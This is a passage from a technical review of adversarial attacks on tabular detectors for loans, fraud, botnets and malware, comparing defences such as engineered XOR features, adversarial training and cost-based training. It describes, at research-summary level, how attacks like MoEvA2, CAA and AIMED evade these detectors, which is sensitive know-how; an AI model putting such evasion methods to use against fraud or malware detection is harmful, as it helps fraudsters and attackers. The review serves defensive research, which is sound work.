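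fₑ = (f₁ is at or above its mean) XOR (f₂ is at or above its mean).

XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of the two statements is true. The new feature, fₑ, adds no information, but its value must now agree with the other two features in every record.

Suppose the mean loan is $15,000 and the mean income is $75,000. A request for $16,000 from someone who earns $60,000 has fₑ = 1, because only the amount is above its mean. If an attack lowers the amount to $14,000, both values are below their means, so fₑ must change to 0, and leaving it at 1 makes the record infeasible.

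The team retrained each model with the added features and checked that its performance on ordinary records stayed similar. They assumed the attacker knew about the new features and rules. The last column shows the results of combining this defence with adversarial retraining.

| Detector | No defence | Engineered constraints | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | 97.48% | 80.43% | 77.23% |
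| Neural network, botnets | 100% | 0% | – |
| Random forest, loans | 41.51% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| Random forest, botnets | 5.41% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Random forest, malware | 39.30% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
| Random forest, phishing URLs | 31.89% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

The attack became more successful only against the botnet forest. The percentages match 22 and 27 flows out of 407, and a difference of five flows could easily come from training a new forest.

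XOR has no useful gradient because it stays constant until a feature crosses its mean and then jumps, so C-PGD's success rate on the loan network fell from 9.85% to zero. MoEvA2 still evaded the same network on 80.43% of loans, so a tester who used only a gradient attack would have wrongly declared it secure.

MoEvA2 uses no gradients, so blocked gradients cannot explain why it also did worse. The distance limit may explain much of it. If the distance counts the added features, the loan attack's limit of 0.2 rules out any change to fₑ, as it does for every yes-or-no feature. The published formula for the number of pairs appears to select 5 features for the loans, which form 10 pairs, and 19 features for CTU-13, which form 171. Moving one of the 19 across its mean switches 18 of the added features. Under the same assumption, that is a distance of at least √18, or 4.24, which exceeds the CTU-13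 limit of 4.0, so the attack could cross a mean only by moving all 19 features across at once.

A real borrower doesn't face this obstacle, because the lender's software computes fₑ from the amount and the income. A request for 14,000 dollars automatically gets the right value. CAPGD's repair step would set fₑ the same way, and a search could too. A fairer test would recompute the added features after every change and leave them out of the distance. Any remaining protection would come from the retrained model itself. Until someone runs that test, the gains in the table are stronger evidence of MoEvA2's limitations than of the detectors' robustness.

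### Adversarial training against CAA

CAA, which combines CAPGD with MoEvA2, is a harder test than either attack alone. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* applied it to networks adversarially trained with PGD, the standard gradient attack. The table gives the share of bad loans each network caught.

| Network | Ordinary training: no attack | CAA | Adversarial training: no attack | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
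| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN but hardly at all for VIME, and it made STG and TabNet much worse. STG had been the most robust of the five models, but after the training it missed 84% of bad loans even without an attack. TabNet missed all of them, and its detection rate on CTU-13 fell from 96.1% to 0.2%.

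A detector can also fail by flagging too many records, which is harder to notice because these percentages measure recall on the malicious class and ignore false alarms. A detector that flagged every loan would score 100%, with or without an attack. On the medical dataset WiDS, adversarial training raised TabNet's score on unaltered records from 79.7% to 98.4% and its score under CAA from 5.3% to 58.4%. Some of that gain may come from flagging many more patients.

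The same doubt applies to a later result. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, an adversarially trained STG caught 81.5% of bad loans under CAA, more than an ordinary STG catches without an attack. Since none of these models separates good loans from bad very well, such a high recall almost certainly means rejecting more good borrowers. Reporting the false-alarm rate next to robust accuracy, or fixing it in advance as Zaro did for intrusion detectors, would resolve the doubt.

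On CTU-13, adversarial training raised VIME's robust accuracy from 40.8% to 94.0% without changing its performance on ordinary botnet flows. But the CAA attack searched for only 100 generations, and a longer search might lower that figure. An undefended RLN also looked safe after 100 generations but failed completely after 1,000.

Tabular foundation models predict from a set of labelled examples, so a defender can protect them by replacing some of those examples with adversarial ones, without changing the model's weights. In the 2025 study, this raised robust accuracy on the loan data from 9.9% to 41.2%. It worked better than adversarial fine-tuning of the weights, but not as well as the best adversarially trained networks.

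In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues call adversarial training the most widely used defence in this field and identify its effect on ordinary accuracy as a key limitation. Feedzai's version had the same drawback. *TabularBench* lets researchers compare more options, as it implements seven defences inspired by image research and covers more than 200 models, trained with and without synthetic records.

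### Defences in FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues compared three defences in their 2026 benchmark. Adversarial training added CAPGD's examples to the neural network's training data. Clipping, a simple form of input validation, limited numerical values to within three standard deviations of the mean. The third defence was the ensemble described earlier. The attack used repair and the mutability mask (Protocol C2) on every dataset except CCFD, where it ran without constraints (Protocol A). The table shows PR-AUC.

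| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

On LCLD, adversarial training recovered all the performance lost to the attack. The defended network ranked attacked loans slightly better than the undefended network ranked unattacked ones. The CCFD results vary too much between runs to rank the defences.

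Clipping could hardly have worked, because the attack may change a feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations, while clipping affects only values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. If payments average 100 dollars with a standard deviation of 200, clipping starts at 700 dollars and has no effect when the attack raises an amount from 150 to 170. But it cuts a fraudulent payment of 2,000 dollars to 700, which removes a warning sign. This may be why clipping lowered PR-AUC on Sparkov from 0.501 to 0.326.

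Adversarial training may be less effective than these results suggest, because Zeng's team used CAPGD both to train the network and to test it, with the same limit on the size of the changes. MoEvA2 or CAA might still evade the defended network. The table also omits that network's PR-AUC without an attack, so it does not show how much the defence worsens detection on ordinary payments.

### Training against costs and profits

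A distance limit spreads protection over cheap and expensive changes alike. Kireev and colleagues instead train the detector against every change that an attacker could afford. Their graph search can take seconds for each record, too slow for training, so they adapted PGD to solve

min over θ of max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to c̄(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

Here ε is a budget in money, and c̄ is a simplified cost that never exceeds the true one. For a category, c̄ is the price of the cheapest switch multiplied by the fraction of the switch made. If a new card costs 20 dollars, a fraudster with 10 dollars cannot change the card. During training, however, 10 dollars pays for half a switch, which turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The training attack can therefore reach every feasible record the fraudster can afford, but also many impossible ones.

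If an attacker wants a profit of at least τ, the budget for each record is the gain minus τ, as in the attack, or zero if that is negative. With τ = 0, training protects a 15-dollar payment against changes costing up to 15 dollars, and a 500-dollar payment against changes costing up to 500 dollars. With τ = 100, it leaves the 15-dollar payment unprotected and protects the 500-dollar payment against changes costing up to 400 dollars.

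Kireev's team compared these defences with a much simpler one, which sets to zero every feature the attacker can change. The resulting model is immune to the assumed attacker, so a trained defence is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than this model.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the ordinary model | Mutable features set to zero | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot accounts (TwitterBot) | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
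| Payments (IEEE-CIS) | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans (HomeCredit) | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For bot accounts, discarding the features costs 0.2 percentage points and solves the problem. The other two datasets leave room for a better compromise.

Training with a fixed budget worked as long as the attacker did not spend more than the defender had assumed. On the payment data, training for a budget of 30 dollars reduced accuracy so much that zeroing the three mutable features was better. This is plausible, since 30 dollars is enough to change all three.

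Training with a fixed budget also protected poorly against profit-seeking attackers. On the home loans, it helped little, and one version, trained for a budget of $4,000, increased the attacker's profit. Training with profit-based budgets worked better when the defender had guessed the attacker's goal wrongly. Even with τ set at $1 million, it cut the attacker's success rate on home loans by 40% without reducing accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend it for a defender who does not know what the attacker wants.

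### Whether infeasible examples are good enough

Kireev's method deliberately trains on some impossible records, and the networks tested with CAA were trained on examples generated by PGD, which ignores domain constraints. In theory, this does not reduce robustness, because a detector that withstands every change within a certain distance also withstands the feasible ones. However, training covers only the changes that the attack finds, which may leave out feasible ones.

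Dyrmishi and colleagues tested how well training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, prepares a detector for realistic attacks. For botnets, they trained neural networks on three parts of CTU-13 and attacked them with FENCE, the gradient attack that changes related features together. None of the PGD examples satisfied the constraints, while all the FENCE examples did.

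| Botnet | Detected under FENCE: ordinary training | Trained on PGD | Trained on FENCE | AUROC without attack: ordinary | PGD | FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.596 |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.800 | 0.788 | 0.719 |

The impossible examples protected the networks as well as the feasible examples did, took about an eighth of the time to generate and did less damage to ordinary performance. However, FENCE was the only attack tested, so the 100% may not hold against a search such as MoEvA2.

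The result for malware was the opposite. The realistic attack was AIMED, which modifies actual Windows program files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. Dyrmishi's team retrained a random forest on 1,500 examples from each of several attacks.

| Forest retrained on | Malware detected under AIMED |
|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 76.25% |
| PGD | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 75.35% |
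| MoEvA2 with constraints | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 95.24% |

Only AIMED's own examples helped. Increasing the number of PGD or MoEvA2 examples to 6,000 made no difference. Every example from the constrained version of MoEvA2 satisfied the written rules, so satisfying them was not enough to make an example useful for training.

To explain the contrast, the team compared the direction and size of the changes each attack made. The cosine similarity between two changes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.88 to 0.97 between PGD and FENCE, but 0.39 between AIMED and each of the other malware attacks. On the Neris data, PGD and FENCE also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. MoEvA2 changed mostly byte frequencies in the malware files, while AIMED also changed which system functions a program imports.

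The attacks differed even more in the size of their changes. On average, AIMED moved each malware file 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program that the forest recognised, while the other attacks moved files only about 0.02 times that distance. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of realism from that of size. Infeasible examples might have helped if their changes had been much larger or in AIMED's direction, and Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest developing attacks that imitate realistic examples in this way.

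The attacks used to train a fraud detector would have to imitate what fraudsters do after a rejection, such as switching to a new card or device. The small numerical changes in FraudBench's adversarial training cannot train a network to handle such switches.
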